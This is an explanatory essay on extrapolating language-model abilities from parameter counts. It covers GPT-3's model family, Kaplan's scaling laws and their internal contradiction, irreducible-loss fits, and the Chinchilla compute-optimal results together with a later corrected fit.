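# Extrapolating AI capabilities from GPT-3's parameter count

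## What does it mean to extrapolate from GPT-3's parameter count?

GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network that predicts text and can therefore write it. The American company OpenAI built it and published it in May 2020. It has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, while its predecessor GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. GPT-3 also performed much better than GPT-2, and many people extrapolated from this to ask what a model with trillions of parameters would do. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, wrote in 2020 that extending GPT-3's performance into the future suggests the answer to life, the universe and everything is "just 4.398 trillion parameters". The writer Gwern Branwen quotes this line in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, his long essay on GPT-3.

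The number is a joking reference to Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a supercomputer works for millions of years on the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything, and answers 42. Two to the power 42 is about 4.398 trillion. Adams's characters then find that they never knew what the question was. The remark has a somewhat similar problem, because a parameter count isn't an answer until someone specifies what the model should be able to do. Still, 4.398 trillion parameters was not an outlandish size. It is about 25 times the size of GPT-3, and OpenAI had just increased its parameter count 117-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

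Others extrapolated in earnest. Branwen had expected the gains from size to fade by about 100 billion parameters. When they did not, he concluded that it would be "both possible and useful to head to trillions of parameters". *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop at Stanford with researchers from OpenAI, records one participant's view that the growth of capabilities with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". Several others there expected the trend to hold for models much larger than GPT-3. In a follow-up essay, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen recalls that people at first scoffed at the GPT-3 paper, seeing it as a waste to train so large a model for moderate gains in test scores. Half a year later, he writes, researchers were calling the result obvious, something one gets "just" by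 extrapolating.

People have continued to extrapolate from parameter counts. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, a picture comparing GPT-3's parameter count with a supposed 100 trillion for GPT-4 circulated on social media. Two copies drew five million views, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, whose author accepts blame for spreading the false figure. *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (2025) makes a more technical extrapolation. It measures how quickly long runs of failures become rare as models attempt a task, plots that rate against model size on logarithmic axes, and extends a straight line to sizes nobody has built. It calls the straight line an optimistic assumption. The largest network it projects this way would need 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> of Nvidia's H100 chips just to hold it in memory, and those chips would cost about 40 million times Apple's market value.

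That paper then considers when such sizes might be reachable, and supposes that the largest trainable model starts at 1 trillion parameters and doubles in size every 18 months. How large models will become depends on money, chips and engineering. The separate question here is what a model of a given size will be able to do.

### The vocabulary

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that it would have given a higher probability to the token that actually follows in the training text. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in training.

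The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, in units called nats. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 nats, 0.1 gives 2.30, and 0.01 gives 4.61. People quote the average loss over a long stretch of text that the model did not train on, and lower is better. The average cannot fall to zero, because even a perfect model could not fully predict text.

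Researchers often report the same quantity as perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among 20 possibilities. On the Penn Treebank, an old collection of English text, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.8. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that the new model lowered this to 20.5. In nats, the loss fell from 3.58 to 3.02. That 0.56-nat drop alone gives a reader no obvious way to tell what GPT-3 can do that GPT-2 could not.

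Training compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how the parameters should change. C is therefore roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The rule holds for dense models such as GPT-3, which use all their parameters on every token. A larger model can take the same compute as a smaller one if it trains on fewer tokens. Brown and colleagues point out that their model with about 3 billion parameters took roughly the same compute as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model almost ten times smaller, at 355 million parameters, that trained on far more tokens.

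Finally, few-shot testing gives a model some worked examples inside the prompt, typically 10 to 100 in GPT-3's case, followed by a new case to complete, without changing the model's parameters. A one-shot test gives a single example, and a zero-shot test gives only an instruction. Before GPT-3, the usual way to get a language model to perform a task was fine-tuning, which is further training on thousands of examples of that task. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Its few-shot score beat the models that other groups had fine-tuned for the task.

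### Eight models, 300 billion tokens each

The extrapolation followed two years of growth in model size. Brown and colleagues list earlier models with 100 million parameters (the first GPT), 300 million (Google's BERT), 1.5 billion (GPT-2), 8 billion, 11 billion, and 17 billion (Microsoft's Turing-NLG). GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier dense language model. *Survey of Generative Methods for Social Media Analysis* (2021) dates the first GPT, with 117 million parameters, to June 2018, GPT-2 to February 2019, and GPT-3 to May 2020, so parameter counts grew 1,500-fold in 23 months.

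The extrapolation was appealing because OpenAI had trained a whole family of models. Alongside the 175-billion-parameter model, Brown and colleagues trained seven smaller ones on the same mixture of text and tested all eight on the same tasks. Each trained on 300 billion tokens. Models from different companies make a poor basis for a curve because their data and designs differ. The compute figures below come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), a later paper that lists the training runs of several model families; the last column is simple division.

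| Parameters (N) | Layers | Training tokens (D) | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 | 300 billion | 2.25 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 2,400 |
| 350 million | 24 | 300 billion | 6.41 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 857 |
| 760 million | 24 | 300 billion | 1.37 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 395 |
| 1.3 billion | 24 | 300 billion | 2.38 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 231 |
| 2.7 billion | 32 | 300 billion | 4.77 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 111 |
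| 6.7 billion | 32 | 300 billion | 1.20 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 45 |
| 13 billion | 40 | 300 billion | 2.31 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 23 |
| 175 billion | 96 | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.7 |

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-3 models is a fairly clean experiment on size, because the data, the basic design and the length of training stayed the same. OpenAI did adjust some training settings to suit each model, using more text per update and smaller corrections for the larger ones.

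D is the same for every model in the table, so compute rises in proportion to parameter count, and both grow about 1,400-fold from the smallest model to the largest. A graph of scores against parameters therefore has the same shape as a graph against compute, and comparing the eight models cannot separate the effects of the two. The models are also unevenly spaced in size. Each of the seven smaller models is at most three times the size of the one before it, but the largest has 175 billion parameters, more than thirteen times as many as the 13-billion-parameter model before it, so the end of the curve from which people extrapolated depends on a single model.

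The best-known graph of the GPT-3 family plots average accuracy on 42 benchmarks against parameter count. Accuracy rises with size in the zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot settings, and it rises faster in the few-shot setting than in the zero-shot one. Brown and colleagues offered the graph as a heuristic and warned against treating the average as a rigorous benchmark. AI Index (2021), Stanford University's annual survey of the field, reprinted an adapted version without that warning to show how scale affects accuracy.

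### From size to ability

To predict from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters what a model with trillions of parameters will be able to do, one has to argue that more parameters lead to a lower loss, that a lower loss leads to higher test scores, and that higher scores mean abilities people can use. Each step relies on different evidence.

Before GPT-3 appeared, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted formulas relating model size to loss, using many training runs. They found that loss falls with size along a power law, so multiplying the size by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. GPT-3 was in part a test of this, and Brown and colleagues found that the trend continued for two more orders of magnitude with at most a slight departure. However, their graph plots loss against training compute rather than model size. When they state the law in terms of size, they add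 the condition "with enough training data".

Loss and test scores are less closely related. Brown and colleagues write that loss correlates well with performance on many downstream tasks, which test something other than the next-token prediction the model was trained on, and their eight models improved fairly smoothly on most of these tasks. But Lukas Finnveden cautions in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* that the scaling laws for loss don't directly predict benchmark scores. To project GPT-3's results to larger models, he had to fit separate curves to the scores.

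Scores also depend on how the prompt is written. LAMBADA is a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. When OpenAI's researchers changed the prompt from a plain passage to a few worked fill-in-the-blank examples, GPT-3's accuracy rose ten points, to 86.4%, while the smallest model's fell by almost twenty. The slope of the curve therefore depends partly on the prompt format the testers choose. On a few tests, such as the reading-comprehension sets RACE and QuAC, even the full GPT-3 scored poorly when given examples in the prompt.

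Much of the excitement in 2020 was about how benchmark scores translated into useful abilities, and the evidence came mostly from people trying the model out. Branwen thought that no one would have expected the range and humour of GPT-3's writing from its raw benchmark scores. AI Index similarly suggested that the skills users kept discovering, such as producing a website from a description, would be hard to define, let alone measure. If the scores missed abilities that GPT-3 already had, a projected score for a larger model describes little of what that model would do. Scores can also overstate ability, since a model that does well on a test may not do well at the work the test represents.

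All three steps depend on a seldom-stated assumption about everything besides the parameter count. The survey of generative methods attributes the growing coherence of the GPT series simply to the number of parameters. This is nearly right about the architecture, since OpenAI kept GPT-2's design with a modest change to how the model attends to earlier text, but it leaves out the data. Brown and colleagues describe their approach as scaling up "the model size, dataset size and diversity, and length of training". GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, while the filtered web pages that made up most of GPT-3's training mixture came to 570 gigabytes. OpenAI had also filtered non-English documents out of GPT-2's data, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French, but let more of them into GPT-3's. Some of GPT-3's improvement at translation may well come from that decision.

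Anyone extrapolating from GPT-3's parameter count also has to decide how much data the larger model trains on, and that choice changes which model is being predicted. Take Hinton's 4.398 trillion parameters. If the training data stay at 300 billion tokens, the amount used for every model in GPT-3's family, the model trains on 0.07 tokens per parameter and needs about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, 25 times GPT-3's compute. If the data grow in proportion to the parameters, keeping GPT-3's ratio of 1.7 tokens per parameter, the model needs about 7.5 trillion tokens, some fifteen times all the text OpenAI had collected for GPT-3, and about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, more than 600 times GPT-3's compute.

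## What did the first scaling laws establish about loss and model size?

OpenAI published the formulas behind many of these extrapolations on 23 January 2020, four months before GPT-3. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted them to transformers, the same kind of neural network as GPT-2 and GPT-3. The smallest of their models had 768 parameters and the largest had 1.5 billion, about as many as GPT-2.

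The researchers trained their models on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted up. It holds 96 gigabytes of text, or about 23 billion tokens, of which the researchers set aside 660 million to measure the loss. To test the effect of dataset size, they also trained models on subsets as small as 22 million tokens. A standard run processed 131 billion tokens, or about six passes through the collection.

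### Which parameters count

A transformer is a stack of layers, and with the same number of parameters it can be deep and narrow or shallow and wide. Kaplan and colleagues held the parameter count fixed, varied the shape, and found that the loss hardly changed. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of a model with GPT-2's shape, 48 layers of width 1,600. By the size law given below, lowering the loss by 3% takes about 1.5 times as many parameters. That factor is small compared with the two-million-fold range of model sizes in the study, so the parameter count, N, can describe a model reasonably well on its own.

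In these laws, N is the number of parameters excluding the embeddings. An embedding table turns each token into a list of numbers before the first layer processes it, and its size is the vocabulary (50,257 tokens here) times the width of the model. The rest of the model has roughly 12 × layers × width<sup>2</sup> parameters. A one-layer model of width 8 therefore has about 400,000 parameters in its embedding table and only 768 elsewhere. When Kaplan and colleagues included the embeddings, deep and shallow models of the same total size had different losses, but nearly all models with at least two layers fell on one curve once the embeddings were excluded.

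Leaving embeddings out of the parameter count barely affects GPT-3, where they make up about 0.6 billion of 175 billion parameters. But in the smallest model in the GPT-3 family, they make up about 40 million of 125 million. Small models affect the slope of the curve as much as large ones do, so plotting the same models by total parameters gives a somewhat different slope.

### The laws and their conditions

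Kaplan and colleagues give separate power laws relating loss to parameters, data and compute. Each law holds only as long as nothing else is the bottleneck.

| Input | Loss (nats per token) | Condition | Effect of doubling the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> / N)<sup>0.076</sup> | Enough data, and training until the loss stops falling | Loss × 0.95 |
| Tokens, D | (5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> / D)<sup>0.095</sup> | A large model, and training that ends when the loss on new text stops falling | Loss × 0.94 |
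| Compute, C | (3.1 × 10<sup>8</sup> / C)<sup>0.050</sup> | The best model size for that compute, enough data, and small enough batches | Loss × 0.97 |

The unit of compute here is the petaflop/s-day, which is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. A batch is the text a model processes between one update of its parameters and the next.

The large constants have no deeper meaning because they depend on how the researchers split text into tokens. The constant 8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> is the parameter count at which the size law gives a loss of exactly 1 nat. The exponents matter more. With an exponent of 0.076, increasing the parameter count tenfold multiplies the loss by 0.84, and halving the loss takes about 9,100 times as many parameters.

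Here is the size law worked through for GPT-2, for GPT-3, and for the 4.398 trillion parameters of Hinton's joke:

| Parameters | Loss by the size law | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 2.30 | 10.0 |
| 175 billion | 1.60 | 5.0 |
| 4.398 trillion | 1.26 | 3.5 |

These figures are for text like WebText2, so they do not match the Penn Treebank losses quoted earlier. Going from GPT-2's size to GPT-3's lowers the predicted loss by 30%, and going from GPT-3's size to Hinton's lowers it by another 22%.

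The figure of 1.26 nats is not a forecast, because the formula assumes unlimited data and 4.398 trillion parameters is about 2,900 times the size of the largest model in the study. The formula also has no floor. It gives 1 nat at 88 trillion parameters and 0.70 nats at a hundred times that, and it continues towards zero, which no model can reach. Kaplan and colleagues say the trend must flatten at some point, but they saw no sign of this in their data. Their rough estimate of where it might flatten comes from a conflict between their laws, described below, and is not part of the formula.

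### Size and data together

In practice no one has unlimited data, so Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a joint law for a model of size N and a dataset of D tokens:

L(N, D) = [ (6.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> / N)<sup>0.74</sup> + 1.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> / D ]<sup>0.103</sup>

The bracket adds a size term and a data term. The data term vanishes when data are plentiful, leaving a law in model size alone, and the size term vanishes when the model is enormous, leaving a law in data alone. When one term is much larger than the other, shrinking the smaller one hardly changes the sum.

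For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the size term is 78, the data term is 60, and the loss is 1.66. For a model with 4.398 trillion parameters and the same 300 billion tokens, the size term drops to 7 and the loss to 1.54. The data term is still 60, so no further increase in size could bring the loss below 1.52. Training the larger model on 7.5 trillion tokens, which would keep GPT-3's ratio of tokens to parameters, gives a loss of 1.26. The 25-fold increase in parameters therefore lowers the loss by 0.12 nats if the data stays fixed and by 0.40 if the data grows in proportion. These numbers are not predictions, since they lie far outside the range of the fit, but they show how much an extrapolation from size alone leaves out.

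The joint law also gives the amount of data a model needs to keep a shortage of text from noticeably raising its loss. This amount grows as N<sup>0.74</sup>, so a model eight times larger needs about five times the data. A model with a billion parameters needs about 23 billion tokens, which is all of WebText2. A model of GPT-3's size needs about a trillion, more than three times what GPT-3 was trained on.

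The fitted constants are imprecise. The data constant is 5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> when Kaplan and colleagues fit the data law alone and 1.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> in the joint fit. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows one way such constants become hard to estimate. If every training run had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, and the exponents for size and data were equal, researchers could estimate only a weighted sum of the two constants. Kaplan's exponents are close to equal, but his team varied size and data separately, which helps distinguish the constants.

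### Why the paper favoured larger models

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and a longer run. To work out the best choice, Kaplan and colleagues fitted another formula, for the loss of a model partway through training:

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> / N)<sup>0.077</sup> + (2,100 / S)<sup>0.76</sup>

S is the number of updates, adjusted for batch size. Ten times as many updates shrink the training term almost sixfold, while ten times as many parameters shrink the size term by only 16%. Training therefore lowers the loss quickly at first, then very little. By then nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the size term, which only a larger model can reduce.

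A developer should therefore train a larger model and stop early, when the loss is still about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach. Kaplan and colleagues compare this with training a smaller model to within 2% of its eventual loss. Stopping early reaches the same loss with 2.7 times as many parameters, 7.7 times fewer updates and 65% less compute. As the compute budget C grows, the best model size N grows as C<sup>0.73</sup> and the data as C<sup>0.27</sup>, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as many tokens.

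*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, points out that this advice seems to contradict the exponents, because doubling the data lowers the loss more than doubling the parameters does. But the data law describes a model trained repeatedly on a limited text until it stops improving. Processing a token uses compute even if the model has seen it before, and larger models learn more from each token. Other researchers later shifted the recommended split strongly towards data, and *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced the original advice by copying the 2020 training set-up.

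OpenAI followed this advice with GPT-3. Brown and colleagues write that, because of Kaplan's analysis, they trained much larger models on many fewer tokens than was typical. Kaplan's formula for the best model size gives roughly 500 billion parameters for GPT-3's compute, which is even larger than the model OpenAI trained.

### Where the laws contradict each other

Kaplan and colleagues devote a section of their paper to explaining why their laws cannot all be true at large scale. Their recipe uses little extra text as compute grows. If a model never sees the same text twice, the number of tokens follows from the compute C and the model size, and comes to about 40 billion × C<sup>0.26</sup>. The data law then gives the lowest loss that this much text can support. That minimum falls roughly as C<sup>−0.03</sup>, while the loss predicted by the compute law falls as C<sup>−0.05</sup>. The predicted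 loss starts out higher but falls faster, so it must eventually drop below the minimum.

The table works this out from the constants in the paper.

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Tokens used | Loss by the compute law | Lowest loss by the data law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 billion | 2.66 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 130 billion | 2.11 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 440 billion | 1.68 | 1.58 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 trillion | 1.33 | 1.41 |

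In the last row, the compute law gives a loss of 1.33 nats, but under the data law, no model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens can get below 1.41. At least one of the laws has to fail before that point.

The joint law also leads to the same problem. To avoid overfitting, where a model fits the peculiarities of its training text and stops improving on new text, data would have to grow with compute as C<sup>0.54</sup>. Under the compute-efficient recipe, data grows with an exponent only half as large. Taken literally, these trends imply that a large enough model would overfit even if it saw each piece of text only once.

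Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10<sup>4</sup> petaflop/s-days, 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, 10<sup>12</sup> tokens and 1.7 nats per token. They warn that these values could be off by an order of magnitude in either direction, because the two lines are nearly parallel and a slight change in either slope moves the crossing a long way. For example, the rounded constants behind the table give a crossing at about 10<sup>5</sup> petaflop/s-days, 6 trillion parameters and 1.5 nats per token.

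"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" offers two explanations of the crossing. The obvious one is that the laws break down at or before that point. The other, which the paper calls a conjecture, is that a transformer at the crossing has extracted all the reliable information in text. In that case, 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss, and the curve would level off at the crossing or earlier. Hinton's 4.398 trillion parameters lie beyond the paper's estimate of the crossing, so under either explanation the paper does not support the size law's prediction of 1.26 nats.

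### GPT-3 as a test

GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, about a third of the way to the estimated crossing. Brown and colleagues plotted the loss of their eight models throughout training, along with six tiny ones that had as few as 100,000 parameters. For any amount of compute, one of the models has the lowest loss, and these lowest points lie close to a power law:

L = 2.57 × C<sup>−0.048</sup>

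At 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the formula gives 1.73 nats. Kaplan's compute law, fitted to models at most a hundredth of GPT-3's size, gives 1.76. The agreement is impressive because GPT-3 was also trained on a different mixture of text and had twice the context length (the amount of preceding text a model can use).

The size law predicts a lower loss for GPT-3, 1.60, because it describes a model trained until it stops improving, and GPT-3's training ended well before that point. A compute-efficient run should end with a loss about 10% higher, which is again 1.76. The test therefore supports the compute law, but it supports the size law only through the theory that connects the two. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* makes the related point that the smaller GPT-3 models trained on far more data than was efficient for their size, so a plot of the family's loss against parameter count doesn't show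 the best loss for a given compute budget.

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, plots loss against non-embedding parameters for a later family of models on several collections of text. The points lie roughly on a straight line from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, but Gopher departs noticeably from it. The line still held on one collection of books, while Gopher was far off it on a set of texts for summarisation. The paper leaves open whether Gopher had trained too little or the power law fails at that size. In either case, extending the line from the smaller models would have given a misleading estimate of Gopher's loss.

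### Adding a floor

In October 2020 Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, repeated the exercise with images, video, pictures with captions, and mathematics problems. They added the term that the language laws lacked:

L(N) = L<sub>∞</sub> + (N<sub>0</sub> / N)<sup>α</sup>

L<sub>∞</sub> is the irreducible loss, and the power law now describes only the reducible part. If a large enough model could match the data perfectly, L<sub>∞</sub> would equal the entropy of the data, which is their inherent unpredictability. The reducible loss would then measure how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

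The floor makes the loss curve flatten as models grow. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, the fit is 2.20 + (63 / N)<sup>0.13</sup>, where 2.20 is the floor. The formula gives a loss of 2.32 for a model with a billion parameters and 2.29 for one with ten billion. The total falls by just over 1%, but the reducible part falls by 26%. Henighan and colleagues argue that such small gains can still matter, and classifiers they built from their image models kept improving as the loss approached its floor.

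For language, however, "Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling" could not meaningfully estimate the entropy of text, the level below which loss cannot fall, even with the data from GPT-3. Its size law for language, refitted to the GPT-3 models, is (1.47 × 10<sup>14</sup> / N)<sup>0.070</sup>, where N is the number of parameters. This gives 1.60 nats at 175 billion parameters and 1.28 at 4.398 trillion, close to the earlier law. Like that law, it has no constant term, so the predicted loss would keep falling toward zero as models grow. The paper cautions that the largest language models had not trained to convergence.

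Leaving out the constant also affects the exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits six Pythia models, each trained on 300 billion tokens, with and without a constant. The exponent changes by nearly a factor of two, and the fit error by almost a factor of ten. According to the paper, the same is likely true of Henighan's exponent of 0.070. A power law plus a constant isn't straight on logarithmic axes, even if part of it looks straight, so the familiar straight line may always have been an approximation.

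Henighan and colleagues also returned to the contradiction, which they found in image models too. They hypothesize that small models learn inefficiently and need several passes to learn everything they can from their data, while larger models need fewer. Part of the improvement with compute would therefore come from larger models using their data more efficiently. Once models learn all they can from their data, the loss could fall only as fast as the data law allows, so the compute curve would bend near the point where the two laws cross. They add that the best balance between model size and data might change as a result. *the scaling inconsistency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took the argument to mean that data would soon replace model size as the limit on performance.

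### What the authors left open

The 2020 laws describe regularities in the loss of transformers on text, and they hold well over the range of sizes the researchers trained. Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other web pages, where loss fell with size at nearly the same rate from a slightly higher level. LSTMs, an older kind of network, did as well as transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones, so the curve depends on the architecture, though it hardly depends on a transformer's shape.

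The researchers acknowledged several gaps in the paper. They fitted the smallest datasets poorly, did not experiment with ways to get more out of limited data, and may have tuned some training setting badly. Most importantly, they had no theory of why the laws hold, and they wrote that without one it is difficult to say when the laws can be trusted. Theorists are still working on this. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) assumes that the next token becomes more predictable, along a power law, as a model uses more of the preceding text, and tries to derive the loss from that.

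Kaplan and colleagues also left open whether a lower loss makes a model better at relevant language tasks, which they said was important to investigate. They warned that a smooth loss curve may hide what look like qualitative changes in ability. They compared this to economic growth, where the smooth total doesn't show the particular inventions behind it.

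## Why does the same parameter count give different losses?

Two models with the same number of parameters can have quite different losses if one of them trained on more text. In 2020 and 2021, most developers made their models larger but kept the training text at around 300 billion tokens, the amount used for GPT-3. In March 2022, DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) argued that this wasted much of the compute. It estimated that Gopher, DeepMind's own model with 280 billion parameters, was at least four times too large for the compute used to train it. To check, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test.

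### Three ways to find the best size

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate from the results how a developer should divide a compute budget between model size and the amount of training text.

In the first method, the researchers trained each model size for four lengths of time, the longest 16 times the shortest. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which run had the lowest loss. The best model size and the best number of tokens both grew as C<sup>0.50</sup>, where C is compute.

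The second method used nine fixed compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Within a fixed budget, a larger model is trained on fewer tokens. A model that is too small can't make good use of all its text, and one that is too large is trained on too little. The loss plotted against size therefore forms a valley, with the best size at the bottom. Across the budgets, the best model size scaled as compute to the power 0.49, and the number of tokens as compute to the power 0.51.

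The third method fitted one formula to all the runs and calculated the best split from it, which gave 0.46 and 0.54.

All three methods imply that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model about 3.2 times larger on about 3.2 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as much text. The first method gives 20.2 billion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and 205 billion tokens for one with ten billion, hence the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. A model of GPT-3's size would need 3.7 trillion tokens by the first method and 4.3 trillion by the second, 12 to 14 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

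### Chinchilla against Gopher and GPT-3

The table gives some of the scores that Hoffmann and colleagues report, as percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Chinchilla (70 billion) | Gopher (280 billion) | GPT-3 (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.6 | 60.0 | 43.9 |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 65.1 | 54.4 | not given |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 77.4 | 74.5 | 76.2 |
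| HellaSwag, common sense | 80.8 | 79.2 | 78.9 |
| Winogrande, common sense | 74.9 | 70.1 | 70.2 |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions | 83.7 | 79.3 | 60.5 |
| Natural Questions, general knowledge | 35.5 | 28.2 | 29.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 72.3 | 61.3 | 71.2 |

On MMLU, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, the same in two and worse in four (college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios).

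Gopher is the fairer comparison because it used roughly the same compute and drew on the same collection of text. But besides changing the ratio of text to parameters, DeepMind gave Chinchilla a newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and stored the parameters more precisely during training. These two changes clearly helped when the researchers tried them on a model with 680 million parameters, so part of Chinchilla's lead probably comes from them. Chinchilla also trained on more than four times as much text, which may have included more of the test material. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge this and put less weight on the tests of raw text prediction, where such overlap matters most.

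The comparison between Chinchilla and GPT-3 is less controlled, because Chinchilla used about 1.9 times GPT-3's compute and trained on different text. Such differences can have a large effect. Gopher trained on the same number of tokens as GPT-3 and has only 1.6 times the parameters, but it scored 16 points higher on MMLU.

### The formula

The fit from the third method is

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7 / D<sup>0.28</sup>

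This time N includes the embeddings.

The constant 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which the early scaling laws for language left out. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters. Even a perfectly trained model of size N stays above the irreducible loss, and ten times as many parameters cut this gap by 54%. The third term is the loss added by limited training, because the model is trained on only D tokens with a limited number of updates. Ten times as much text cuts this term by 48%.

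Because the terms are added, increasing the number of parameters doesn't reduce the third term. The table below applies the formula to several models, including one with the 4.398 trillion parameters from Hinton's joke, trained on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. LaMDA is from Google, and MT-NLG is from Microsoft and Nvidia.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
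| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 0.07 | 0.30 | 2.05 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.04 | 0.26 | 1.99 |
| Hypothetical | 4.398 trillion | 300 billion | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1.96 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

These losses are for DeepMind's text and tokenizer, so they are not comparable with the 1.73 nats that OpenAI's formula gives for GPT-3. They also don't account for any difference in the quality of the models' training data.

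GPT-3's size term is only 0.06 nats, so adding parameters could lower the loss by at most that much. A 25-fold increase, from 175 billion to 4.398 trillion parameters, would lower it by 0.04 nats. Chinchilla has less than half of GPT-3's parameters, which makes its size term 0.02 nats higher, but its data term is 0.09 nats lower.

The hypothetical model would take 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, more than 13 times Chinchilla's compute, and still have a higher loss. With the same compute, a developer could train a model with 257 billion parameters on 5.1 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.86.

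In Kaplan's joint law, the same 25-fold increase on the same text lowered the loss by 0.12 nats, three times as much. That law puts size and data inside one bracket, so they interact, while Hoffmann's formula keeps them in separate terms. Which form is better is still an open question. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with Kaplan's coupling of the two terms. On one large set of training runs, its error when extrapolating to larger models was about a third of Hoffmann's, though the two did about equally badly on the most distant runs.

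### The corrected fit

The results of Hoffmann's third method didn't quite match those of the other two. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI explained why in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered it from a figure in Hoffmann's paper, where each dot's position shows a model's size and compute and its colour shows the loss. This gave them 240 usable runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01.

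The published formula fitted these points badly, and its margin of error was suspiciously narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

DeepMind's Chinchilla paper had two mistakes. It rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, and because the number of training tokens is so large, the rounding inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also averaged the errors over the runs when it should have added them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it had found the best fit. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this.

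The corrected formula is

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 / N<sup>0.348</sup> + 2,085 / D<sup>0.366</sup>

The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but DeepMind trained Chinchilla on about 20. The corrected constants imply about 20, which agrees with the first two methods.

Here is the central comparison again, to three decimals and using the full precision of each fit:

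| Model | Hoffmann, as printed | Hoffmann, unrounded | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.002 | 1.976 | 2.009 |
| 4.398 trillion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 1.962 | 1.935 | 1.969 |
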